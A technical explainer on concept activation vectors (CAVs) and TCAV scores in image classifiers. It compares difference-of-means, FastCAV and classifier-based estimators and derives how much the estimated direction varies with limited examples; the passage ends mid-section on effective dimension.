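# How accurate and how stable are concept activation vectors estimated from limited data?

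## What a concept activation vector is and why it varies from sample to sample

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, which the next layer processes in turn. The list that a chosen layer produces for one input is the input's activation at that layer, a vector of d numbers. A single number in this vector rarely matches anything a person would name, so researchers who want to explain a network in ordinary words often look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the d numbers. One such combination might be high for pictures with stripes and low for pictures without them. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction of this kind, estimated from labelled examples.

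*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and a test built on them, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). An analyst can pick a concept after the network has been trained and define it with a few dozen pictures, without changing the network. But the vector depends on which pictures the analyst used, and so does any conclusion drawn from it. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) gives the example of a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. An analyst might conclude from the first score that the concept favours the class, but from the second that it has no consistent effect.

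### The original procedure

Kim and colleagues use the running example of whether stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" output. The analyst gathers n_c concept examples (photographs of striped things) and n_r non-concept examples (photographs picked at random, so many papers call them "random examples"). The analyst then runs all of them through the network and records the activation f(x) of each input x at one layer. In a convolutional network, a layer's output is a grid with a width, a height and a number of channels. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into a vector, so its dimension d is the product of the three.

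A linear classifier then computes w · f(x) + b and assigns the input to the concept class if the result is positive. The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The CAV is the vector w, which is perpendicular (normal) to this boundary and by convention points to the concept side. Several methods can estimate it, from support vector machines to subtracting the average activation of the non-concept examples from that of the concept examples.

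The CAV can now serve as a probe of the rest of the network. Write h_k for the function that takes an activation to the network's output for class k, before any conversion into a probability. The sensitivity score of an input x is

S_k(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · w

The gradient ∇h_k gives the rate at which the class output rises with each of the d activations. Its inner product with w is therefore the rate at which the output changes when the activation moves along the CAV. Kim and colleagues scale w to length 1, which affects the size of the score but not its sign.

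To get from single pictures to a whole class, take the set X_k of inputs that belong to class k and count:

TCAV_k = (number of inputs x in X_k with S_k(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in X_k)

A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that for 90% of zebra pictures, a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra output. The score uses only the sign of each picture's sensitivity, so a tiny positive value counts as much as a large one, and pictures with sensitivities near zero can make the score unstable.

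Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets. To filter out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random examples. They then run a two-sided t-test of whether the resulting TCAV scores average 0.5, and discard the concept for that class and layer if the test cannot reject 0.5. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, they used the test to discard some high scores for "dotted" in the zebra class, and "striped" always ranked first among the CAVs that passed.

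### Readable, stable, used

Three questions about a CAV are easy to confuse: whether the concept is linearly readable from the layer, whether the estimated direction is close to the one that unlimited data would give, and whether the network uses the concept. They require different measurements, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

Readability is measured by the classifier's accuracy, which is how often it puts new examples on the right side of its boundary. Kim and colleagues measured this on a held-out set one third the size of the training set. Colours were readable at every layer, while accuracy for objects and other more abstract concepts rose in later layers. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) give 80–95% as the usual accuracy of CAV classifiers.

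A classifier can be right every time with a CAV that points far from the natural direction, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the vector is good. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the concept activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the point (10, 0) and the non-concept activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The natural CAV points along the horizontal axis. If we tilt it by an angle θ, the two centres lie 10 cos θ apart along the tilted vector, and each disc still extends 1 to either side of its centre. A suitable threshold separates the discs perfectly as long as 10 cos θ is more than 2, which holds up to a tilt of about 78 degrees.

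Real networks show the same gap. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) fitted CAVs with 60 concept images and 60 random images, using 30 different random sets in turn, and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). On Inception-v3, another image classifier, support-vector CAVs had an average accuracy of 0.93 but an average pairwise cosine similarity of only 0.338, or an angle of about 70 degrees. A mean-based estimator on the same network had nearly the same accuracy, 0.95, but a cosine similarity of 0.795, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in stability.

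A direction can also be stable when its classifier is inaccurate. If the two classes overlap almost completely but the analyst has a million examples of each, the direction may be very well determined even though the classifier is barely better than chance. Stability means only that the estimate is close to what unlimited data of the same kind would give. Resampling cannot show whether that limit is itself a faithful direction for "striped".

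A network can encode a concept without using it in its predictions. For example, a layer may carry information about stripes that later layers do not use. The gradient is then perpendicular to the CAV, and the sensitivity score is zero however accurate the classifier is. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy, which bears on whether the network encodes a concept, from sensitivity scores, which bear on whether the concept plays a part in the prediction.

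Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV scores reflect a network's use of a concept, separately from whether the concept can be read from its activations. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained four networks on them, each with a different share of wrong captions, and then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that had relied on the captions would do badly. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score of the image concept were both high. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. The check is approximate and covers only a few networks.

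### Where the variation comes from

The network and the layer stay the same from one run to the next, but the examples used to compute w change. Because these examples are drawn at random, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) treat the CAV as a random vector in *Concept Activation Vectors*.

CAVs also vary with the choice of concept examples, but common practice doesn't measure this variation. Nicolson and colleagues describe analysts rerunning TCAV with the same concept set and a new random set each time, and they fit 30 CAVs this way in their own experiments. Suppose an analyst does 500 such runs with the same 30 photographs of striped things, 20 of which happen to show clothing. The 500 vectors may agree closely with one another, but all of them will be biased towards clothing. A colleague with different photographs of striped things could get a vector well outside their range. The cosine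 similarities above also omit this variation, because Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept images fixed while they changed the random ones.

Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept set fixed in their theorems because they want to know how many random examples are enough. In an appendix, they vary it by subsampling a pool of concept examples. The spread of the CAVs generally fell as the concept set grew, for image, tabular, text and image–text models. The choice of concept examples therefore contributes to the variation in CAVs, and reruns that never change the concept set understate the total variation. *α-TCAV* treats both the concept examples and the random examples as randomly drawn, which is the right description for asking whether another team would find the same direction.

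The non-concept examples are the second source of variation and the easiest to study, because an analyst can draw more of them from any large unlabelled collection.

The third source of variation is the optimiser. Many classifiers have no closed-form solution, so the software searches for one step by step, often from a random starting point or with the examples in random order, and two fits to identical data can differ. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this for logistic regression on a small network trained on census data. Different starting points gave nearly overlapping curves, and changing the optimiser (Adam, AdamW or stochastic gradient descent) altered the amount of variation but not the way it fell with more examples. They conclude that most of the variation comes from the sampling of random examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the low similarity of their support-vector CAVs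 partly to a non-deterministic optimiser, though they did not measure its share. Their layers have hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so a result from a small tabular network may not carry over. Fitting the same data twice and comparing the results would show how much the optimiser contributes. An estimator that only averages activations does not have this source of variation.

A TCAV score has one more source of variation, the particular zebra pictures in X_k. It affects the score but leaves the vector alone.

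### Mean, covariance and total variance

We need three standard quantities to measure this, and two dimensions are enough to illustrate them. Suppose four samples are possible, all equally likely, and they lead to the CAVs (2, 0), (6, 2), (4, 2) and (4, 0).

Their mean is (4, 1). The first entry misses its mean by −2, 2, 0 and 0, so its variance, the average squared miss, is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. The second entry misses by −1, 1, 1 and −1, which gives a variance of 1. The covariance of the two entries is the average product of their misses, (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1. It is positive because the entries tend to be too large together or too small together. The covariance matrix collects these values:

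Cov(w) = [ 2 1 ; 1 1 ]

with the variances on the diagonal and the covariance in the other two places. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal, here 2 + 1 = 3. Wenkmann and Garreau use the trace as their measure of a CAV's variability, and Schnoor and colleagues adopt it in *α-TCAV* under the name of total variance:

T = trace(Cov(w)) = the sum of the variances of the d entries of w

T is also the average squared distance between an estimated CAV and the mean CAV. In the example, the four squared distances are 5, 5, 1 and 1, which again average 3. T is zero only if every sample gives the same vector.

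This spread can change the sign of a sensitivity score. An input whose gradient is (1, −3) has a score of 4 − 3 = 1 under the mean vector and 4 − 6 = −2 under (4, 2), so whether it counts for or against the concept can depend on which sample was used to estimate the vector.

T depends on differences in length as well as direction, so (2, 0) and (4, 0) both add to the total even though they point the same way. It also depends on scale, since multiplying every CAV by 10 multiplies T by 100. A value of T is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the squared length of the mean CAV, which in the example is 16 + 1 = 17.

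T, the sum of the variances of the CAV's entries, also depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose each entry has a standard deviation of 0.2 over repeated sampling, and so a variance of 0.04, and the mean CAV has a squared length of 25. T is then 4 in 100 dimensions, well below 25, but 4,000 in 100,000 dimensions. If the concept still moves only a few activations, so that the squared length stays at 25, the noise is 160 times as large as the signal, even though each entry is no noisier than before.

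### How many examples, how many dimensions

Figures of that order are not unusual. Wenkmann and Garreau report that Broden, a collection of images with concept labels used in much of this research, has about 50 pictures per concept on average. Kim and colleagues found 30 pictures per concept enough for some of their results. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60, because accuracy on three networks stays high from that number upward. Their recommendation addresses readability, and the number needed for a stable direction may be quite different.

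BERT-base, a widely used text model, has 768 activations per token, and flattened image layers have far more. Schmalwasser and colleagues give 100,352 dimensions after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 1,049,600 for the last layer of the more recent EVA-02. The Inception-v3 layers in their comparison average 206,169 dimensions against 120 examples, or about 1,700 dimensions per example. The full covariance matrix of a CAV with 100,352 entries has about five billion distinct values, so there is good reason to summarise it in one number. The trace depends only on the variance of each entry, and an analyst can estimate it by fitting the CAV on repeated samples and adding up the d variances.

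### Notation

The covariance matrices Σ_c and Σ_r, which describe how activations vary between inputs within a class, are easy to confuse with Cov(w), which describes how the estimated vector varies from one sample to another. Collecting more examples generally shrinks Cov(w) but doesn't change Σ_c or Σ_r. Papers also use different symbols. Wenkmann and Garreau write n for the number of concept examples and N for the number of random ones, while the two papers by Schnoor and colleagues number the classes, with 1 for non-concept and 2 for concept.

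| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | number of activations in the chosen layer |
| f(x) | activation of input x |
| w | the CAV, pointing from inputs without the concept towards inputs with it |
| n_c, n_r | numbers of concept and non-concept examples |
| μ_c, μ_r | mean activations of all concept and all non-concept inputs |
| Σ_c, Σ_r | covariance matrices of those activations |
| δ = μ_c − μ_r | mean difference |
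| Cov(w) | covariance matrix of the CAV over repeated sampling |
| T | total variance, the trace of Cov(w) |
| S_k(x) | sensitivity score of input x for class k |
| TCAV_k | share of class-k inputs with a positive sensitivity score |

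## Choosing how to compute the vector

An analyst can use several formulas to compute a CAV from the activations of the concept and non-concept examples. Even with unlimited data, some converge to the mean difference δ and others to the direction that best separates the two classes, and the angle between these directions can be large. More examples only bring an estimate closer to the direction its formula converges to, so the analyst needs to choose between the directions first.

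### The formulas

Write a_i for the activation of example i, n for the total n_c + n_r, and m_c and m_r for the average activations of the concept and non-concept examples in the sample. The difference-of-means CAV is

w = m_c − m_r

The sample averages converge to μ_c and μ_r, so w converges to δ. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call this estimator PatternCAV and derive it from a regression. They use least squares to predict each activation from the label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activations. The d slopes form the vector. With labels of 1 and 0, each slope is the difference between the two class averages.

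FastCAV, the mean-based estimator of Schmalwasser and colleagues, points from the average m of all n activations to the concept average:

w = m_c − m

The overall average is m = (n_c m_c + n_r m_r)/n. Substituting it gives

w = (n_r/n)(m_c − m_r)

as Schnoor and colleagues note. With 30 concept examples and 90 non-concept examples, FastCAV is 0.75 times the difference of means, and with equal numbers it is half. Schmalwasser and colleagues then scale the vector to length 1, which removes the factor. FastCAV and the difference of means are therefore the same direction under two names. Only their thresholds can differ, because FastCAV draws its boundary through m, which lies closer to the average of the larger class.

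The remaining estimators are linear classifiers. Give each concept example the label t_i = 1 and each non-concept example the label t_i = −1. Ridge regression fits these labels by least squares, with a penalty λ on long vectors. It minimises

(1/n) Σ_i (t_i − w · a_i − b)² + λ|w|²

over w and the offset b. The solution is

w = (2 n_c n_r/n²) (S + λI)⁻¹ (m_c − m_r)

where S is the covariance matrix of all n activations taken together and I is the identity matrix.

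Logistic regression models the probability that an input has the concept as 1/(1 + exp(−(w · a + b))). Making the observed labels as likely as possible then means minimising

(1/n) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−t_i (w · a_i + b)))

usually with a penalty on w as well. The linear support vector machine (SVM), the most common choice for CAVs, minimises

(1/n) Σ_i max(0, 1 − t_i (w · a_i + b)) + λ|w|²

An example adds nothing to this sum once it lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. The vector therefore depends only on the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, which are called support vectors.

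### What the classifiers converge to

Let Σ be the average of Σ_c and Σ_r, weighted by the shares of the two classes. As examples accumulate, S converges to Σ + k δδᵀ, where k = n_c n_r/n² and the second term comes from the distance between the classes. The limit of the ridge vector therefore satisfies

(Σ + λI + k δδᵀ) w = 2k δ

Whatever w is, δδᵀw is a multiple of δ. Moving it to the right-hand side leaves (Σ + λI)w equal to a multiple of δ, so

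w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ

Without a penalty, the target is Σ⁻¹δ. This is also the target of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that estimates Σ and computes Σ⁻¹(m_c − m_r) directly.

Logistic regression and the SVM have no such formula in general, because their limits depend on the full shape of both distributions. But if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, and the penalty goes to zero as the sample grows, their limits are also proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. Both losses fall as the average scores of the two classes move apart. So among vectors w that give the scores w · a the same spread within each class, both losses are lowest for the one with the largest w · δ, which is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. If the covariances differ, the two classifiers can converge to different directions.

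These limits assume far more examples than dimensions. With fewer, a classifier cannot learn Σ well enough to reach its target.

### A two-dimensional example

Take a layer with two activations. The concept raises the first by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged, so δ = (1, 0). Within each class both activations have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8:

Σ = [ 1 0.8 ; 0.8 1 ]

Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −0.8)/0.36

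The classifier direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), which is about 39 degrees from δ. It gives a large negative weight to an activation whose average doesn't change with the concept.

The negative weight helps because the two activations share noise. Suppose the first responds to stripes and to brightness, and the second only to brightness. A high first activation could come from stripes or from brightness, and subtracting 0.8 times the second activation removes much of the effect of brightness. Along δ, the class averages are 1 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 1. Along (1, −0.8), the averages are still 1 apart, but the variance is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6. For normal distributions, equal classes and a threshold halfway between the averages, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

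The same tilt can also make a sensitivity score wrong. A step along (1, −0.8) raises the first activation and lowers the second. Suppose the output depends only on the second activation, with gradient (0, 1). The score is correctly 0 along δ, but it is −0.8 along the classifier direction, so an analyst would conclude that stripes count against the class. With gradient (1, 2), the score is 1 along δ but 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 along the classifier direction, so a positive effect appears negative. Collecting more data would not correct this error.

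### Filters, patterns and units

Pahde and colleagues base their account of this problem on a 2014 brain imaging paper by Haufe and colleagues, who distinguish a filter, a set of weights that extracts a signal from measurements, from a pattern, which is how the signal appears in those measurements. Classifier weights are a filter and δ is a pattern. A good filter also has to cancel distractors, meaning anything in the activations unrelated to the concept, whether noise or another concept. Its weights therefore reflect the distractors as well as the concept.

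The two directions are the same only if multiplying δ by Σ leaves its direction unchanged, for example when the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances. An analyst with a good estimate of Σ can multiply the classifier vector by it to recover the direction of δ. In the example, Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along δ.

Pahde and colleagues work out the tilt for a signal along the first axis, independent noise of variance σ² on both axes, and a distractor of variance 1 along (sin τ, cos τ). For a fixed distance between the class averages, the vector with the least variance within each class is

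(1, −sin τ cos τ/(σ² + cos² τ))

At τ = 45 degrees and σ² = 0.125, this is (1, −0.8), the direction in the example. They prove that lower variance improves the expected objective of logistic regression and, on separable data with a large enough sample, of an SVM. They repeated the simulation in 1,024 dimensions with 100 further distractors. The SVM's direction again changed with the angle of the distractor, while the difference of means stayed close to the true direction.

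Rescaling an activation causes a separate problem, because it changes the two vectors in opposite ways. Multiplying one activation by γ multiplies its entry in δ by γ but divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by γ, so that every w · a_i stays the same. For example, if δ = (1, 1) and Σ is the identity matrix, both methods give (1, 1). Multiplying the first activation by 10 changes δ to (10, 1) and the classifier vector to (0.1, 1), which are 79 degrees apart.

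Sensitivity scores computed with δ stay the same under this change, because the gradient with respect to the rescaled activation shrinks by γ while the entry of δ grows by γ, leaving their product unchanged. With the classifier vector, both the gradient and the vector's entry shrink, so the score can change even though the network still computes the same function. Rescaling the activations before fitting reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues remark that CAV studies commonly omit this step.

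### Tests with planted concepts

Nobody knows the true direction for "striped" in a trained network, so Pahde and colleagues used artificial concepts whose effect they could measure. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 skin lesion photographs. In a set of 12,611 hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, they brightened 20% of the pictures in one group. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by one beak or wing while the other parts varied at random. For a given picture, the true direction was the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. They scored each CAV by its average cosine similarity to these directions.

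On VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, the difference of means was closer to the true directions than the SVM at every layer and on all three datasets. The SVM separated the classes better, as the theory predicts. At the last convolutional layer, rescaling the activations brought the classifiers closer to the true direction, but not as close as the difference of means.

This comparison favours the difference of means by design, because when an experimenter adds a concept to pictures at random, the average of the true directions is δ itself. The result shows that classifiers tilt away from δ in trained networks as well as in constructed examples, but it can't establish whether δ is the right meaning of "concept direction". In ordinary data, δ also includes every other average difference between the two sets of pictures, such as more clothing in the photographs of stripes.

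Pahde and colleagues then mislabelled a growing share of the pictures without the timestamp as having it. The classifiers' alignment fell quickly, but the difference of means stayed closely aligned. It did so because, if a random share p of the concept examples lacks the concept, their average converges to μ_c − pδ. The difference of means then converges to (1 − p)δ, which is shorter than δ but points the same way.

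Pahde and colleagues also used the bird pictures to test TCAV scores. A network can recognise each class only by its defining part, so the score for that part should be far from 0.5. They measured this distance, which can be at most 0.5. The difference of means reached the maximum on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. The classifier CAVs fell short, although most of them had accuracies above 0.9 on new pictures. On ResNet18 every method reached the maximum, so the tilt doesn't always affect the score. The measure also ignores whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1, even though only a score of 1 correctly indicates that the part supports its class.

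In their last experiment, Pahde and colleagues used CAVs to repair networks that had learned to rely on a planted concept. They trained each network further with a penalty on the squared sensitivity score along the CAV. If the CAV points the wrong way, the penalty suppresses the wrong thing. For the timestamp, accuracy on test pictures that all carried one was as follows:

| Network | No correction | Ridge | Logistic | SVM | Difference of means |
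|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The difference of means ranked first on all four networks, but its very large lead on VGG16 was not typical. Its lead was statistically significant only on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. The gain on VGG16 came with a small drop in accuracy on clean pictures, from 0.82 to 0.80. For brightness, the difference of means did best on VGG16 and ResNet50, tied with logistic regression and the SVM on EfficientNet-B0, and was a point behind logistic regression on the Vision Transformer. For sticking plasters on skin, a concept already in the data, the methods differed by at most 0.03.

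### Ridge regression under a heavy penalty

In ridge regression, the vector (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ turns from Σ⁻¹δ towards δ as the penalty λ grows. In the two-dimensional example, this vector is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8), so its angle from δ is 39 degrees without a penalty, 22 degrees at λ = 1 and 4 degrees at λ = 10.

Schnoor and colleagues give a version of this link for classes of equal size. They write the ridge vector as

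w = (XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹ Xt/√n

where the columns of X are the n activations and t is the vector of labels. For a large penalty they drop XXᵀ/n, which leaves Xt/(λ√n). Setting λ = √n turns this into exactly half the difference of means.

The limit is correct, but a penalty of λ = √n may be far too small to reach it. The matrix XXᵀ/n stretches each eigenvector j by its eigenvalue ℓ_j without turning it. Along that eigenvector, the exact formula divides by λ + ℓ_j and the approximation divides by λ, so the exact component is λ/(λ + ℓ_j) times the approximate one. If λ equals the largest eigenvalue, the exact component along the corresponding eigenvector is only half the approximate one. For it to be 90%, λ must be nine times that eigenvalue.

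The formula has no offset and does not centre the activations, so XXᵀ/n includes the term mmᵀ, where m is the mean activation vector. The largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n is therefore at least |m|², which can be very large because many networks set negative activations to zero, making the averages positive. If 1,000 activations each average 0.5, |m|² is 250. With 120 examples, √n is only about 11, and the ridge vector keeps roughly 4% of the part of the mean difference that lies along m. With 100,352 activations of the same average, it keeps about 0.04%.

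Fitting an offset removes this term, so the penalty only has to be large compared with the largest eigenvalue of Σ. This can still require a large penalty. For 1,000 activations with variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.1, that eigenvalue is about 101. The offset also matters when the classes differ in size. Without one, the limit for 30 concept examples and 90 non-concept examples is 0.25 m_c − 0.75 m_r, which is generally not a multiple of the difference of means.

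Schnoor and colleagues support their claim with synthetic data, on which ridge regression's error rate approached FastCAV's as the penalty grew. Similar error rates are weak evidence of similar directions, and the synthetic data may not have the large averages of real activations. An analyst can check whether the directions are similar by computing the cosine similarity between the ridge vector and m_c − m_r. Some software adds the penalty to the sum of squared errors instead of the average, so the penalty has to be n times as large for the same effect.

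### Speed and agreement in practice

FastCAV only adds up n vectors of d numbers, while the SVM software that Schmalwasser and colleagues used passes over the same data repeatedly. They report that FastCAV is 46.4 times faster on average and up to 63.6 times faster. These figures fit their results for the layer just before the final classification. The speedup was sometimes larger when averaged over all the layers tested. On Inception-v3, for example, the average time per CAV fell from 44.7 to 0.4 seconds, a factor of about 110. At those speeds, computing 500 CAVs for one concept and layer takes about six hours with the SVM and three minutes with FastCAV.

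A smaller rerun with more estimators gave much shorter times of 1.4 and 0.013 seconds on Inception-v3, but their ratio was similar. The ratio is the better guide for other hardware or software. The rerun covered eight networks, and the table gives the lowest and highest averages among them. Similarity is again the cosine similarity between CAVs fitted with different random images.

| Estimator | Seconds per CAV | Accuracy | Similarity |
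|---|---|---|---|
| FastCAV | 0.005–0.04 | 0.83–0.97 | 0.75–0.91 |
| Ridge | 0.15–2.2 | 0.82–0.98 | 0.51–0.68 |
| SVM | 0.5–5.2 | 0.81–0.98 | 0.13–0.53 |
| Logistic | 6.5–11.5 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Linear discriminant | 3.4–55 | 0.63–0.90 | 0.03–0.56 |

FastCAV is about as accurate as the SVM here, although in theory a classifier should separate the classes better. According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, FastCAV and the linear discriminant coincide if activations within a class are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which they call a strong assumption. Their CAVs don't fully support it, since the average cosine similarity between FastCAV and SVM vectors was 0.81 to 0.90 depending on the network, or an angle of 26 to 36 degrees. But with so few examples per dimension, the SVM's estimation error may offset the advantage of its better target.

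The assumption sometimes fails badly. At one layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the SVM reached 95% accuracy on a concept and FastCAV only 55%. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the class averages lie close together compared with the spread of the examples. The SVM was ahead by more than 25 percentage points for only 1% of the CAVs, and FastCAV was ahead by that much for 1.8%.

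The two methods can also support the same conclusion. For the "ladybug" class in GoogLeNet, both produced higher TCAV scores for "polka-dotted" and "striped" than for "zigzagged". The FastCAV scores usually varied less between repetitions.

### Which estimator for which purpose

The difference of means is the best default for sensitivity scores and for adding a concept to activations or removing it. It estimates the average change in activation that comes with the concept, and it has no settings to tune. FastCAV software gives the same direction, so either can be used.

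The tilt helps when the vector is used to decide whether a new picture contains the concept. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier vectors for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which convert activations into concept readings and predict from those readings. Logistic regression suits this use when the analyst also wants a probability. In the rerun, its vectors varied less than the SVM's, but it took longer to fit. Ridge regression is faster, and the analyst can adjust its penalty to move between the two targets, provided the fit includes an offset.

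The main reason to use the SVM is comparability with earlier TCAV studies, many of which used it. An analyst who needs that comparison can also compute the scores with the difference of means, which uses the same activations and takes little extra computation. If the sign of an effect changes between the two methods, distractors or units may be responsible, and the SVM score alone is not good evidence about the concept.

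## Working out how far the direction varies and how many examples are needed

The variation of a difference-of-means CAV follows an exact formula, and an analyst can estimate every term in it from a single set of examples. From these estimates, the analyst can calculate the likely angle between the CAV and δ, and how many examples would bring that angle below a chosen limit. There is no formula this simple for CAVs from logistic regression or an SVM.

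### The covariance of a difference of means

Suppose the analyst draws n_c concept examples and n_r non-concept examples, all independently of one another. Each concept activation has covariance matrix Σ_c. The sum of n_c independent activations has covariance n_c Σ_c, and dividing the sum by n_c divides its covariance by n_c². The average m_c therefore has covariance Σ_c/n_c, and by the same argument m_r has covariance Σ_r/n_r. The covariances of independent vectors add, even when one vector is subtracted from the other, so w = m_c − m_r has

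Cov(w) = Σ_c/n_c + Σ_r/n_r

The total variance is the trace (tr) of this matrix:

T = tr(Σ_c)/n_c + tr(Σ_r)/n_r

The derivation holds exactly for any distributions with finite variances, normal or not, as long as the draws are independent, even with five examples per class in 100,000 dimensions. Schnoor and colleagues, who give the formula in *Concept Activation Vectors*, make the same point. Their ridge regression results, however, assume more examples than dimensions and let both numbers grow.

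Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept examples fixed, which removes the first term and leaves T = tr(Σ_r)/n_r. To test this formula, they computed difference-of-means CAVs with 10 to 300 random examples and fitted the curve a/n_r + b to the total variance, where the formula predicts that b is zero. The fit was 4.13/n_r with a negligible constant at one ResNet-50 layer, and 7.24/n_r + 0.0106 at an earlier layer. The formula matched the census network less well. For the concept "male" at that network's input layer, the fit was 8.44/n_r + 0.209, so with 300 random examples the constant is about seven times the other term. The random examples cannot produce this constant, because their contribution is exactly proportional to 1/n_r. Either something else varied between runs or the curve fits badly at large n_r.

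In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues recomputed CAVs for bird attributes 250 times at each of three sample sizes: 40, 160 and 400 examples in total. The variance was again roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples.

### From total variance to an angle

Write the estimated vector as w = δ + e, where the error e averages zero over repeated sampling and has an average squared length of T. Then

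|w|² = |δ|² + 2δ · e + |e|²

and its average is |δ|² + T. An estimated CAV therefore tends to be longer than the mean difference it estimates.

If the error is spread over many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to δ, and its length hardly changes from sample to sample. The vectors δ, e and w then form a right-angled triangle with sides |δ| and √T and hypotenuse |w|. The cosine of the angle between w and δ is |δ|/|w|, which gives

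cos²(w, δ) ≈ |δ|²/(|δ|² + T)

Now take two CAVs from separate samples, w₁ = δ + e₁ and w₂ = δ + e₂. Their inner product is |δ|² + δ · e₁ + δ · e₂ + e₁ · e₂. The last three terms average zero, so the inner product averages |δ|². Each vector has a length of about √(|δ|² + T), and therefore

cos(w₁, w₂) ≈ |δ|²/(|δ|² + T)

The right-hand side is the same ratio as before, which we call r. The cosine between two independent CAVs is about r, and the cosine of each with δ is about √r. We can't observe δ, but with enough examples we can compute two independent CAVs and use the cosine between them to estimate how close each is to δ. For example, if their cosine is 0.64, each has a cosine of about 0.8 with δ.

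### A running example

Suppose a layer has d = 2,048 activations, as ResNet50's last convolutional layer does after averaging over the 49 positions in its grid. Suppose also that both classes have identity covariance, so within each class the activations are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Let |δ|² = 36, so the class means are six standard deviations apart along δ.

With 50 examples per class,

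T = 2,048/50 + 2,048/50 = 81.9

r = 36/(36 + 81.9) = 0.31

The CAV and δ have a cosine of 0.55, so the angle between them is about 56 degrees. Two CAVs estimated from separate samples would have a cosine of 0.31 with each other, or an angle of 72 degrees. Yet each would classify about 95% of new examples correctly.

### The floor set by a small concept set

Adding non-concept examples cannot fully make up for a small concept set, because only the second term of T shrinks. Schnoor and colleagues show that as n_r grows without limit, the covariance of the CAV approaches Σ_c/n_c. In the running example with 50 concept examples, T levels off at 41.0 and the cosine with δ at 0.68.

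| Non-concept examples | T | Cosine with δ | Cosine between reruns with the same concept examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81.9 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 51.2 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 45.1 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 41.0 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The last column shows what an analyst would see after the usual reruns, which replace only the non-concept examples. All the reruns contain the same error from the concept examples, and this error counts as agreement. The expected cosine between reruns is therefore

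(|δ|² + tr(Σ_c)/n_c)/(|δ|² + T)

With 500 non-concept examples, the reruns have a cosine of 0.95 with one another, although each is still 48 degrees from δ.

Schmalwasser and colleagues reported an average cosine of 0.795 between FastCAV reruns on Inception-v3 that used the same concept images. If concept and random images vary equally, the same formula gives a cosine of about 0.59 between CAVs that share no images and about 0.77 between each CAV and δ. These values are rough because 0.795 is an average over several layers.

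### Reading T against the length of the vector

T grows with the length of the vector, so it has to be compared with |δ|². For example, with equal class sizes, FastCAV before scaling to length 1 is half as long as the difference of means, so its total variance is a quarter as large (20.5 instead of 81.9 in the running example). The squared length of its mean is also a quarter as large (9 instead of 36), so r is unchanged and FastCAV is no more stable than the difference of means.

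T can rise even as the direction improves. FastCAV's scaling factor, n_r/(n_c + n_r), is one half when n_r = n_c and grows towards 1 as the analyst adds non-concept examples. With 50 concept examples, increasing n_r from 50 to 500 raises FastCAV's T from 20.5 to 37.2, while its cosine with δ improves from 0.55 to 0.68. T approaches 41.0 as n_r increases further.

Preprocessing has a similar effect. On the census network, Wenkmann and Garreau compared raw activations with activations rescaled in two common ways. The variability fell with more random examples in all three cases, but the amount of variability differed between them.

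Scaling every CAV to length 1 before computing the total variance avoids the problem. For any estimator, the total variance then equals 1 minus the expected cosine between two independently estimated CAVs. In the running example it is about 0.69.

### When a few directions carry most of the variance

Real activations are correlated and have unequal variances, so the error may lie mostly along a few directions. The average of |w|² is still exactly |δ|² + T, but the lengths and angles in a single sample can be far from their averages. An effective dimension measures how widely the error is spread:

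D = T²/tr(Cov(w)²)

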